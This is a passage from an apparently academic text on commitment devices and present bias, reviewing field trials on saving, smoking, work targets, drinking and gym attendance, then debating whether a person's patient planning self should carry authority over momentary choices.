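The same bank took part in a trial with more at stake, reported in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010). Smokers who signed a contract deposited their own money for six months, without interest, and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back, and the rest lost it to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed. They deposited about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly what six months of cigarettes would have cost them. Smokers who already tried to avoid places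 that made them want to smoke were more likely to sign, as one would expect if they foresaw their lapses, but this link weakened once the analysis controlled for other differences.

In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) describe a 13-month field experiment with full-time data-entry workers in Mysore, India. The sample was 102 employees, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. Workers usually earned 0.03 rupees for each field they typed accurately. On randomly chosen days, they could set a target, earning the usual rate if they met it and half that rate if they missed it. A worker who set a target of 6,000 fields and completed 5,500 would therefore earn 82.50 rupees instead of 165. This contract never pays more than the ordinary one, so a worker without a self-control problem has no reason to choose it, yet workers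 chose it 36% of the time. They risked losing half their pay on a bad day, but could limit that risk by setting a low target.

In *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach 2019), 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai visited a study office every day for three weeks and took a breath test. Once a week, some of them chose between payments that depended on arriving sober and payments that didn't. More than a third chose the sobriety payments even when the unconditional ones were higher than the most they could earn by being sober, so they gave up about 10% of their daily income even if they passed every test. A sure loss of this size is the clearest evidence in these trials that people wanted to restrict their future choices. By contrast, few of the students in Augenblick and colleagues' effort experiment would pay even 25 cents for commitment. Heavy drinkers may have had more practice at noticing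 their problem.

Other devices require people to give up much less. According to Giné and colleagues, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found in 2002 that 37 of 51 MBA students chose binding deadlines for their coursework. The students gave up only the freedom to hand work in later. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave American smartphone users an app that let them limit their daily time on other apps. The limits were free, and users could change them from the next day, so setting one is weaker evidence of how strongly a person wants to be restrained than the drivers' choices are.

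### What changed under the device

The table shows the main effects. The savings and smoking results compare everyone who received the offer, including the majority who declined it, with a control group.

| Device | Effect while it applied | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Locked account (Ashraf and colleagues) | After a year, savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos ($8) more, about 81% of the starting balance | A 33% gain after two and a half years, statistically indistinguishable from none |
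| Smoking deposit (Giné and colleagues) | 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to pass the test at six months | 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass a surprise test at 12 months |
| Self-set pay target (Kaur and colleagues) | Output 6% higher for workers who accepted a target | – |
| Sobriety payments (Schilbach) | 13 points more likely to arrive sober, with total drinking almost unchanged | No lasting reduction in drinking |

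The evidence for the savings effect is weaker than the 81% figure suggests. Some clients got the same marketing visit and encouragement to set a goal, but weren't offered a locked account. Clients who were offered one saved 288 pesos more than this group, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have raised their savings by over a fifth. About half the accounts received no deposits after the first. The money deposited doesn't seem to have come from other savings. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that the effect faded because clients rarely used the account after the first year, and that the bank might have needed to visit them and help them set a new goal.

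For the smokers, the 12-month test is the better measure. They knew the date of the six-month test weeks ahead and could pass by abstaining for a few days, whereas they had a day or two's notice of the later test, and no deposit depended on it. Only 21 of the 83 people who signed passed the later test. That is 2.7% of everyone who received the offer, so quitting among signers can't easily explain an effect of 3.4 percentage points or more, even if none of them would have quit otherwise. Either chance inflated the estimate or, as Giné and colleagues consider possible, the offer encouraged some people to quit even though they turned it down. The bank's weekly visits to collect deposits may also have helped people quit, independently of the money at risk.

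The workers' results are more consistent with each other, because two separate signs of present bias tended to appear in the same people. Workers produced 8% more on paydays than at the start of the pay week. Steady discounting alone could explain this only if they discounted the future by 4% a day. Workers with larger payday effects were also 49% more likely to choose targets, and having the option to set one raised their output by 9%.

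The drivers mostly moved their drinking to later in the day, after the breath test. They saved over 50% more at the study office than men who received similar payments without conditions, so staying sober in the afternoon may have been worthwhile. But the payments didn't help a man who had hoped to drink less overall achieve that goal.

Free and soft devices can work too. Self-imposed deadlines improved the students' performance, though the students didn't always choose the best dates. In the phone trial, access to limits reduced use of social media and similar apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, a 2025 trial, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues offered men in Malawi either an ordinary appointment for an HIV test or a deposit that they would lose if they didn't get tested. Appointments more than doubled the testing rate, while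 most of the men who chose the deposit lost it.

### Whether people were glad of it

Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner who promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training run. She may misjudge the pain when she makes the promise, since people forget pain, and she may exaggerate it halfway through the run. Her opinion the next day is useful because by then she has felt the pain and no longer has to keep going.

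The trials contain only a little evidence of this kind. Of the 110 savers whose accounts reached their chosen date, 109 left the money in, as did all six who reached a target balance. Some could have earned higher interest elsewhere at the bank. This might show satisfaction, but half of all the accounts held only the minimum deposit of 100 pesos ($2), and people may neglect to withdraw so small a sum. Among women who had looked time-inconsistent at the outset, those offered the account were more likely to call themselves disciplined savers a year later, but they might have said so even if they resented the lock. Ashraf and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous, since people who can't reach their money may suffer.

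Three years after the smoking trial began, Giné and colleagues' team interviewed three people who had signed the contract. All three had passed the six-month test and recovered their money. Two still didn't smoke, but thought they would have stopped eventually without the contract. The third had relapsed soon after the first year and wasn't sure she would sign again. The interviews included none of the 54 people who failed the test, who had the most reason for regret. Those who failed may have overrated their willpower, like the savers in *When Commitment Fails* who chose weak commitments and then defaulted. Or they may have known their chances and thought a serious attempt was worth risking the money. Giné and colleagues point out that those who failed had deposited much less, about 277 pesos on average against 1,080 for those who passed, which limited their losses.

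The data-entry workers come closest to judging a device from experience, because they could choose it repeatedly after seeing how it affected their pay. Many tried targets early on. After two months, workers with large payday effects were 20 percentage points more likely to choose them than workers with small ones. Workers who often lost half their pay and regretted it would presumably have stopped. But they always chose before work, when effort seemed least unpleasant, and nobody asked for their view at the end of the day.

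### Why so little commitment is for sale

Firms don't do much business selling commitment, although one might expect them to if present bias is common. Schilbach notes that evidence that people will pay for commitment is scarce. In a 2015 article, *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, Laibson attributed the weak demand to naivety, uncertainty and the cost of commitment.

In the original gym example, a naive agent would pay nothing for a guarantee of exercising, while a sophisticated agent would pay up to 1, or less if an injury might make exercising harder. With a 7% chance of injury, the guarantee is worth only 0.16 to the sophisticated agent, so a fee of 0.2 or a tedious form is enough to deter them, even though they know they have a self-control problem.

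Kaur and colleagues expected workers in Mysore to want targets at least as much the evening before work as in the morning, when the work was closer. Demand was about the same at both times, probably because by morning workers already knew how their commute had gone and how fast the network was running. When there was little uncertainty about these things, workers chose targets more often the evening before.

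Weak demand also discourages sellers. A bank may not expect to recover the cost of offering a locked account if it thinks few of its customers both have a self-control problem and know it. Even so, some banks around Mindanao had sold locked boxes before the trial, and many people in developing countries join informal savings groups that require members to contribute.

Employers gain directly when their staff work harder, so they have a reason to fix hours, require a minimum output and supervise work. These terms may also give workers commitment without their having to buy it separately. But the terms come with the wage, so a worker who accepts them may want the discipline or may only want the job.

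## Why choosing a commitment may not show endorsement

The same doubt arises when a device offers only a restriction. Some people accept such a device because they misjudge what it will do for them, and others for reasons that have little to do with self-control.

### Contracts to exercise more, and less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, studied this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional option never pays more, so the obvious reason to choose it is to pressure oneself to go. On a separate page, members chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they went 11 times or fewer. About two thirds also answered both questions for thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

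| Threshold | Chose the contract to go at least this often | Chose the contract to go less often than this | Share of those choosing the first who also chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Nearly half of the gym members who chose a contract to go more also chose one to go less. Members who chose one contract were more likely to choose the other than members who didn't. A member might want help to go more or to go less, but a self-control problem can't explain wanting both at the same threshold.

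Carrera and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of the demand for contracts to go less. Members don't seem to have mistaken these for contracts to go more, because those who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet a contract to go more and less likely to meet a contract to go less. This was true even of members who chose both. Excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks lowered demand for the contracts to go less only from 31% to 30%. The demand also didn't come only from people who rarely went anyway, since members who expected to exceed the limit by two or four visits chose these contracts almost as often.

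Wanting a contract to attend more often didn't identify the members it would influence most. When the researchers gave the 12-visit contract to a random group, it raised attendance by about 3.5 visits among members who had wanted it and by about 4 visits among those who hadn't. The contracts would still have looked successful to someone who measured only take-up and attendance.

### How mistakes and overconfidence create demand

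When few people want an option, mistakes can greatly inflate demand for it, because far more people can wrongly choose it than wrongly refuse it. Carrera and colleagues give the example of an option that 5% of people want, when one choice in ten is a mistake. Of every 100 people, 4.5 choose the option because they want it and 9.5 choose it by mistake. Demand therefore appears to be 14%, and about two thirds of the people who choose the option don't want it.

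Mistakes wouldn't explain why the same people tended to choose both contracts if everyone were equally likely to make them. But some people may find such offers harder to evaluate than others do. Suppose that none of 100 members wants either contract. Sixty of them realise this and refuse both, while the other forty in effect toss a coin each time. Twenty then choose the contract to go more, twenty choose the contract to go less, and ten of these choose both. Half of those who choose the contract to go more therefore also choose the contract to go less, compared with a fifth of all members. People who like to say yes to any offer would produce the same pattern.

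Overconfidence can add to the demand. Members expected to make 11.5 visits in four weeks without any payment for attending, but those who received no incentive made 7.2. Of the members who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it, 35% missed the target and lost the $80. Suppose the extra exercise is worth $15 to a member, whether or not they reach 12 visits. If they think they have a 90% chance of reaching the target, their expected loss is $8, so they accept the contract. If they correctly put the chance at 65%, their expected loss is $28, so they refuse it.

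To test the effect of better information, Carrera and colleagues showed a random group of members a graph of their past visits, asked them to estimate their weekly average, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by one visit a week. This lowered demand by 8 percentage points for the contracts to go more often. In the earlier gym example, where nothing was uncertain, an agent who became slightly more aware of their bias started to want a commitment device. When people may also miss a target because they are ill or busy, those who become more aware of their bias may instead conclude that they would lose their money.

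A model in which people don't choose contracts by mistake predicts little demand for such contracts. If the effort of a visit is equally likely to take any value within a range, and exceeds the benefit at least one time in five, nobody with a β̂ of 0.8 or more wants any commitment. Carrera and colleagues estimate the members' average β̂ at 0.84 and their average β at 0.55. Those who chose the 12-visit contract had almost the same averages, 0.81 and 0.50, so as a group they didn't have unusually severe self-control problems or unusual awareness of them.

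The researchers also used their model to estimate whether the contracts made people better off by the long-run criterion, which removes present bias from a person's preferences. Members who chose the 12-visit contract lost $18.69 on average. The average loss across all members, including those who refused it, was $9.23, because about $10.44 in forfeited payments outweighed a net benefit of $1.21 from the extra exercise. The exercise benefit was small partly because members put off their visits and crowded them into the last days, when some visits took more effort than they were worth. Paying everyone $1.90 a visit would have raised attendance by the same amount, with a net benefit of $4.39 before counting the payments.

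These estimates apply to one gym and one kind of contract. Carrera and colleagues accept that people may choose more carefully when more is at stake, and that the long-run criterion is disputed. The evidence that members chose contradictory contracts doesn't depend on that criterion.

### Penalties that are too weak

When people can set their own penalty, overconfidence may lead them to set it too low. In Anett John's trial, reported in *When Commitment Fails*, a rural bank in the southern Philippines offered 423 people an account that required a fixed deposit every week or two towards a goal such as school fees. Savers chose a penalty of at least 150 pesos ($3.60), or 250 pesos for larger goals, which they forfeited to charity if they fell three deposits behind.

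Of the 423 people offered an account, 114 (27%) opened one, and 63 of these (55%) defaulted. The defaulters forfeited a total of 11,370 pesos, an average of about 180 each, which is roughly a day's wage. Thirty-one of them lost everything they had deposited. The offer still looks successful on average, because bank savings rose by 429 pesos more among people who received it than in a control group, but much of that gain came from the 51 savers who completed their plans.

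John explains the defaults with a model of partial naivety. An emergency can force anyone to miss deposits and pay the penalty, so savers choose the smallest penalty they think will work. In the model, even slightly naive savers therefore choose a penalty that is too small and default, like the gym member described earlier who accepted too small a fine. People who realise they would need a very large penalty may refuse the account.

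The savers' behaviour largely fits this account. Four in five chose the minimum penalty, and 35 of the 63 defaulters made no deposit after the first. Bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the defaults, since people reported emergencies at a rate of only about 3% a week. Among people whose answers to questions about money suggested present bias, those who said they felt little temptation were more likely to open an account and then default, while those who reported strong temptation tended not to open one. But savers with less say over the household budget also defaulted more often, so some may have stopped because saving every week caused arguments at home.

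Not all self-chosen commitments fail in this way. According to John's review of earlier trials, the data-entry workers in Mysore, who set themselves cautious targets, had a 97% success rate.

### Whether the people who reverse are the people who commit

If people accept commitment devices because they foresee their own lapses, those who have just lapsed should be especially keen to accept one. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, tested this with 389 customers of grocery shops in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers joined a free home-delivery programme without knowing it was an experiment. They chose from 20 foods a week before delivery. When the food arrived, the delivery person unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items.

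At deliveries where everyone could make exchanges, 46% of customers changed their order, ending up with less fruit and vegetables and more calories. Before later deliveries, the researchers asked customers to choose between having the chance to make exchanges again and committing to their order. Overall, 53% committed, including 44% of those who had earlier made exchanges and 60% of those who hadn't. These figures imply that roughly three in five of the people who committed hadn't made exchanges earlier, so they had shown no reversal that commitment could prevent. Offering commitment had no detectable effect on what people received.

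Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. Some customers who made exchanges may also have been happy with the result and wanted to be able to make exchanges again. People who expected to keep their order anyway gave up little by committing to it.

The welfare estimates don't settle which explanation is right. The exchanges made the typical person who reversed about 5% worse off according to the preferences customers showed when ordering, but better off by about as much according to those they showed at the door. A third estimate, which used only foods that a customer either chose both times or rejected both times, implied that the exchanges made half of those who reversed worse off. By all three measures, offering commitment made no difference to the welfare of about 80% of customers.

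Another approach is to measure people's sophistication independently of their demand for commitment. Zhang and Greiner (2020) tried this in *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, with 87 participants at an Australian university. They asked how long each person would wait for a larger gift-card payment, and used the answers to construct a future choice on which that person would be expected to change their mind. Participants could then fix the choice in advance. The proxy for sophistication was a working-memory test in which participants solved sums while remembering letters.

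Time inconsistency and memory scores did not predict who would commit, either separately or together. People who were both present-biased and good at the memory test were more likely to say they would take a hypothetical savings commitment. The null result is weak evidence against a link between sophistication and commitment, because someone can have an excellent memory and still be overconfident about their self-control. Zhang and Greiner also inferred time inconsistency from answers given in one session, a method that Halevy showed can misclassify people.

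One of Zhang and Greiner's results does suggest that people find such choices difficult. In some questions, participants who committed to the payment they currently preferred would also receive it three days sooner. In the paper's analysis, both sophisticated and naive people should accept this offer, but only 44% to 55% of the inconsistent participants did.

### Other reasons to accept

People may accept a commitment because someone is watching. *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* (Exley and Naecker, 2016) describes a field experiment in which participants could agree to give up money if they failed to follow through with an action. Significantly more people agreed when the choice was public. Exley and Naecker suggest that people use commitment to signal something about themselves to others. A person who commits for this reason may value looking disciplined more than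 the behaviour itself.

Participants in an experiment may choose a commitment because they feel they ought to agree, or because they assume a researcher wouldn't offer them something useless. In a gym experiment by Carrera and colleagues, even members who didn't expect a payment of $1 a visit to change their attendance valued the offer at more than they expected to earn from it. Carrera and colleagues take this as a sign of social pressure. Of the 33 studies of commitment they reviewed, only 17 mentioned confusion, social pressure or similar explanations.

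A device can also protect people from others. Some people in John's trial were instead offered a locked account like Green Bank's, and those who faced many requests for money from relatives, friends and neighbours were more likely to accept. A woman who locks away her savings for this reason may want to save as much next month as she does today. Her choice is good evidence that she wants to save, but it doesn't show that she endorses one of her own preferences over another, because her preferences may not conflict.

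### Better ways to ask

Researchers can reduce these problems by changing how they offer commitment. Offering opposing contracts, as at the gym, identifies some, but not all, of the people whose acceptance is weak evidence of endorsement. Carrera and colleagues found that members who chose only the contract to go more were no more willing than others to pay for a change in their behaviour.

Asking people how much a commitment device is worth to them provides more information than asking whether they want it. Suppose a device would make everyone $1 worse off, but half of people overestimate its value by $3 and the other half underestimate it by $3. If the device is free, half will accept it. If researchers ask what it is worth, half will answer $2 and half will answer −$4, which gives the correct average of −$1. Researchers have to allow negative answers, because recording each −$4 as zero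 would raise the average to $1 and make the device look worthwhile.

Carrera and colleagues asked gym members how often they would go if they were paid various amounts per visit, and how much each payment scheme was worth to them. A member who expects to make 8 visits and has no wish to change their own behaviour should value a small increase in the payment at 8 times the increase. If they value it more, they are willing to pay for the extra visits it would lead them to make. Excluding the $1 payment, where social pressure seemed to affect the answers, members would pay an average of $1.78 for each extra visit. Members who expected no change in their attendance would pay approximately nothing extra, as they should if the method works.

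By this measure, members did want to change their behaviour and were partly aware of their bias. The information about past attendance raised what members would pay for a change, as one would expect, even though it lowered demand for the contracts. But the measure is much better for groups than for individuals. About a third of the individual answers were negative, and a member's result at one payment level was only weakly correlated with their result at another (0.17). This noise may help explain why the measure barely predicted who chose a contract, although it predicted other signs of awareness.

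Researchers can also ask people whether they still want a commitment device after they have used it. At the end of John's trial, savers could order the same account for a second round. Ordering wasn't financially binding, but it required a lot of paperwork and a new savings plan. Only 29% of those who had defaulted ordered again, compared with 65% of those who had succeeded. Some successful savers may have had nothing further to save for. The responses suggest that many defaulters no longer wanted the commitment they had chosen.

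### What a commitment is worth as evidence

How much a further question adds after someone has accepted a free device depends on why people accept. In the example where 5% want a device and one choice in ten is a mistake, only about a third of those who accept it want it. If researchers offer it again and people's mistakes on the two occasions are unrelated, about 81% of those who accept twice want it. But if the others accepted because they say yes to everything, they will accept again and the share will still be about a third. An opposing offer would identify these people. A price or a private choice is more useful if the others accepted to please or impress someone.

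The evidence is much stronger when a person forecasts a lapse, pays to prevent it, refuses the opposite contract and chooses the device again after living with it. An observer can then be fairly confident that the person wants the restriction, at least when choosing it. Someone who always chooses when calm may still misjudge what resisting temptation will feel like.

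## Should the patient long-run self have authority?

Suppose an observer knows that a smoker wants to be kept from smoking on Monday, having ruled out confusion, social pressure and other doubtful reasons for accepting a commitment device. When Monday comes, the smoker may want a cigarette just as sincerely. To conclude that the earlier wish should prevail, the observer needs a further argument, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether a good one exists.

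A single reversal makes their answers easier to compare. Consider the quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a β of 0.6 and a daily δ of 0.99, who plans to wait for 110 dollars on day 31 but takes 100 dollars when day 30 comes. Assume this person spends each payment on the day it arrives and gets one unit of enjoyment from each dollar.

### The case for the planner

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, recommend judging a person's welfare by the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1, though they acknowledge that economists haven't agreed on any criterion. The long-run criterion keeps ordinary discounting, so the 110 dollars are worth 108.9 dollars when seen from day 30, and taking the 100 dollars instead is a loss of 8.9 dollars.

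A common argument for the criterion is that the person prefers to wait on all but one of the days. On each of the thirty days before day 30, they would rather wait, and they prefer the 100 dollars only on day 30. A preference that appears on one day and contradicts the preference held on the thirty days before it looks more like a disturbance than the person's own view.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, raise two objections to favoring the patient view because it holds at more dates. First, counting dates is only one way to measure how common a preference is. If economists counted the choices people actually face, decisions about what to do now might outnumber decisions about distant dates, which would make the impatient preference more common. Second, the best circumstances for judging can be rare, and someone could argue that people understand their needs best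 when those needs are immediate and concrete.

The count also depends on the shape of the discount function. Suppose exercising takes 16 units of effort and brings a benefit one period later. With a β of one half and a δ of 1, every earlier self would accept any benefit above 16, and only the self at the gym door demands more than 32. With the hyperbolic weights of the original gym example, the required benefit falls gradually with distance, from 32 at the door to 24 one period earlier, 21.3 two periods earlier and 17.6 nine periods earlier. If the benefit is 22, the self one period earlier also refuses, so the self at the door is not the only dissenter. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the quasi-hyperbolic form captures the psychology better, because most of the bias concerns the present moment, but they concede that little direct evidence compares the two forms.

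An actual planner also differs from the impartial judge that the criterion describes. In the gym example, joining and exercising was worth 1 to the agent about to buy the membership, but without discounting it is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13. If the membership cost 3 instead of 1, the plan would be worth −1 to the buyer and 11 without discounting, so the buyer would refuse a plan that is worthwhile by the long-run criterion. The criterion uses the preferences of a hypothetical self for whom all the costs and benefits are still in the future, whereas a commitment device reveals the preferences of a real planner, for whom some of them are immediate.

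The economists Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo, critics of behavioural paternalism, object that the choice of standard is arbitrary. An inconsistency shows that two preferences can't both guide a person's plans, but not which one the person should give up. The person waiting for 110 dollars could become consistent by treating every day's delay as they treat the first, multiplying the reward's value by 0.594 for each day. They would then plan to take the 100 dollars and would take it.

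That much impatience would be extraordinary, since a pleasure a week away would count for less than 3% of one today. For milder impatience, O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that someone who cared 1% more about today than tomorrow, at a constant daily rate, would care roughly 40 times more about today than about the same day next year, and they say that nobody does. This is a good reason not to apply the impatient rate to a person's whole life, but it doesn't show that caring somewhat more about today is a mistake.

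### Whether a calm judge is a fair one

Another argument for the planner is that calm people judge better. It works well in some of Schelling's cases, such as a drowsy person freezing in the woods who refuses to get up and move, because that person isn't fully alert and can't appreciate the danger. Schelling's harder case comes from an old film of *Moby-Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab begs them to stop, although he knows what an untreated wound would do, and afterwards he bears them no grudge.

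Schelling at first thought this was an easy case, because he would have thanked the sailors too. He then wondered what the thanks would prove, since the person giving them no longer faces the iron. He imagined recovering, thanking everyone, and learning that his other leg was infected and needed the same treatment. He might then want to take back his thanks, in case people treated them as permission to do it again.

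The people who judge such cases have the same difficulty. Schelling writes about getting up in the morning only when he is awake, he notes, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no representative. Bystanders also have an interest, because they want other people to be sober, punctual and even-tempered. Schelling concludes that both selves may be authentic, in which case choosing between them is like weighing one person's gain against another's loss. He doubts that anyone can measure whether an hour of agony is worth the life it saves. He still favours the Ahab who wants to live, but describes this as taking sides. Read's *Which side are you on?* (2006), an article on the ethics of self-command, takes its title from the same question.

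Whether the calm self knows more has to be checked case by case. Calm people are often better at remembering consequences, but projection bias makes them worse at predicting hunger, pain and craving, which are often what the decision is about.

### Patience that goes too far

The far-sighted self is sometimes the one that needs restraining. Schelling points out that people who normally sympathise with dieters stop doing so when the dieter is a girl with anorexia. Elster proposes that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead and constrains the other. This is uncomfortable here, because someone with anorexia may plan meticulously to avoid eating, and the proposal would then count that self as authentic. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) offers one explanation of how self-control becomes excessive. People can make their choices consistent by treating each one as bearing on all later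 choices of the same kind. The paper considers this the most effective method, but one with compulsive side effects. For example, a miser who sees every small purchase as the start of ruin can never safely buy anything.

The long-run criterion can correct some excesses of this sort. Suppose a workaholic gives later benefits 20% too much weight when choosing (β = 1.2). A day off is worth 10 in immediate enjoyment, and working would bring a later benefit of 9. The workaholic plans in advance to rest, but on the day work seems worth 1.2 × 9 = 10.8, so they go to the office. Setting β to 1 favours the day off, as the workaholic had planned. Some people even commit themselves to pleasure. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson found in 2002 that some people chose a luxury prize over cash of equal or greater value so that they wouldn't spend the money on necessities.

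However, a miser who always prefers saving never reverses that preference. Because β is already 1, the criterion gives no grounds for correcting the miser's choices, even if the miser regrets at the end of life having saved so much. Milder forms of this regret may be common. Kivetz and Anat Keinan reported in 2006 that people's guilt about choosing pleasure over work faded with time, while their sense of having missed out after choosing work grew. An observer who assumed that the patient choice is always the reflective one would misjudge what these people prefer on reflection.

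### A rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists try to avoid choosing between selves by asking what the person would choose without errors of reasoning. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They say nobody has explained how that agent's reasoning would produce consistent preferences.

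"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front of the counter. It also describes SuperReasoner, an imaginary person who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If these facts don't settle whether the enjoyment or the health benefit matters more, he makes no error by following the same inclination as Joe. His choices then also depend on the display, so an economist can't use them to discover what Joe really prefers.

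The same applies to the choice between 100 and 110 dollars. With perfect information and arithmetic, the person on day 30 would know that they were giving up 10 dollars to avoid a day's wait, but that knowledge wouldn't require them to stop caring more about today. Perfect self-control would let them act on their judgement of what is best, but it wouldn't settle the dispute over which judgement that is.

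Reflection can also resolve a conflict without uncovering a preexisting preference. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred 500,000 dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of 2.5 million to an 11% chance of 500,000, and holding both preferences violates his own theory of rational choice. He reframed the problem by asking himself whether he would give up 500,000 dollars for a 10-in-11 chance of 2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he changed his second answer and felt he had corrected an error. He had let his inclination in a third situation decide between the first two. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct solution.

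They acknowledge limits to their criticism. A household that pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake by any standard. They also accept that a model with a far-sighted and an automatic system may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, and the reluctant daily smoker is a similar case. For everyday inconsistencies, they suggest a more modest practice called regularisation, in which economists impose consistency on the data because their models require it, much as a statistician might assign someone with two homes to a single address. An economist could then set β to 1 without claiming to know what the person truly wants.

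In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Beck argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without an inner rational agent. But if structural rationality only requires a person's attitudes to fit together, it doesn't favour patience, since a thoroughly impatient person can be coherent.

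### Ranking options without choosing a side

Some criteria give no single self authority. One of them counts an option as better only if all of a person's selves prefer it. Some behaviour fails even this test. The naive person described earlier, who passed up a benefit of 1 at no cost and later bore a cost of 1 for no benefit, did worse by every self's preferences. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that this criterion and the long-run criterion frequently lead to the same conclusions. Taken literally, the agreement test can be too permissive. If each self cares only about the present and future, the test doesn't rule out saving everything for the last day of life, because the last self would object to any other plan.

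Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion that refers only to choices. One option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person chooses differently between two options at different times, the criterion does not rank them. The table shows how large the payment on day 31 must be for each criterion to rank it above 100 dollars on day 30, for a person who starts on day 0.

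| Criterion | Payment needed on day 31 |
|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | Just over $101 |
| Agreement among all selves | Just over $168 |
| Bernheim and Rangel, counting only choices that the person settles in one decision | Just over $168 |
| Bernheim and Rangel, counting every way of reaching the choice | About $457 million |

Only the long-run criterion ranks the $110 above the $100. An adviser who follows any other criterion has no reason to steer the person towards either payment. The self on day 30 would need about $168 to be persuaded to wait, since 0.594 × 168.4 is just over 100.

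The last figure is so large because people sometimes reject a good option when they expect to waste it. Suppose the later payment is 170 dollars, but every day someone will offer a smaller, immediate treat in exchange for it. On day 30 the person would give it up for a treat worth about 101 dollars. On day 29, foreseeing this, they would give it up for about 60, and by the same reasoning they would give it up on day 1 for a fraction of a cent. On day 0 they would therefore rather lock in the 100 dollars. Because they chose the 100 dollars when the 170 was available, the criterion can't rank the 170 higher. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with short periods and a noticeable bias, the full criterion may give useful answers only over short horizons.

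Bernheim and Rangel therefore consider which choices an economist might exclude. Counting only choices that people settle in one decision favours the planner. For ordinary budgets, which let people shift spending between any two periods, the best plan is then the one that the person prefers at the start. They regard this as some justification for the long-run criterion, provided the first period is short. But the planner wins because later selves can't choose for earlier dates, so economists can't observe what those selves would have chosen. That is no evidence that the first self is wiser. For example, if the 110 dollars came with an extra cent on day 0, the self on day 30 could no longer choose between the two complete packages, so only the choice on day 0 would count and the 110 dollars would win.

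Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking a person which of their choices should count can't show whether choices made at a distance deserve more trust than choices in the moment, because the answer is itself a choice made at a distance. Commitment devices are open to the same objection. Someone who pays on day 0 to block the 100 dollars reveals foresight and how strongly they want to wait, but an observer who doubted the authority of the self on day 0 has no new reason to accept it.

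### Evidence of error

Evidence about mistakes can be a reason to favour one choice over another without assuming that patience is better. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that people make after misperceiving their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right, and nobody concludes from this that they prefer to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel call cue-triggered drug use a mistake for the same kind of reason, citing evidence that the cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) develop this approach in *Behavioral Public Economics*. They treat a choice as a mistake when the person has misunderstood the options and would choose differently if they understood them.

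If the person took the $100 because they had forgotten that the larger payment was only a day away, an economist could exclude the choice on day 30. The payment needed on day 31 would then fall from $168 to $101, and an adviser would have good reason to recommend waiting. If the person understood both offers, present bias alone would not count as a misunderstanding, so the conflict would remain.

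Sometimes the plan is based on a mistake. The person who had the clinic lock the kitchen underestimated how unpleasant fasting would be, so under this approach an observer would discard the plan and respect the request for the key. This criterion is the hardest of all to apply because the observer needs evidence about what the person believed at each point. It also makes the most use of that evidence, which can support either the plan or the later request.

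### Identification, resolve and later selves

Some philosophers base a desire's authority on something other than patience. In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt contrasted two addicts with the same craving, one who wants to be free of it and one who is content to be moved by it. In Frankfurt's view, a desire has authority for a person when they identify with it, meaning that they want it to be the one they act on. A smoker who has a cigarette on Monday while wishing the craving had no power over them still identifies with the desire to abstain. A person who takes the 100 dollars on day 30 with no such reservation identifies with that choice, whatever they planned a month before. Gary Watson objected that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire, so its authority needs explaining too.

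Michael Bratman and Richard Holton look to intentions instead. People make plans partly so that they don't have to decide everything afresh, and a plan they dropped whenever their preferences shifted would be useless. Bratman suggested that someone facing temptation has reason to keep to a plan if, at the end, they would be glad they had kept to it and would regret giving in. The person who waits for the 110 dollars would probably pass this test, but the person in the locked clinic probably would not. Schelling's doubt about Ahab's thanks also applies here, since it is easier to look back on an effort than to make it.

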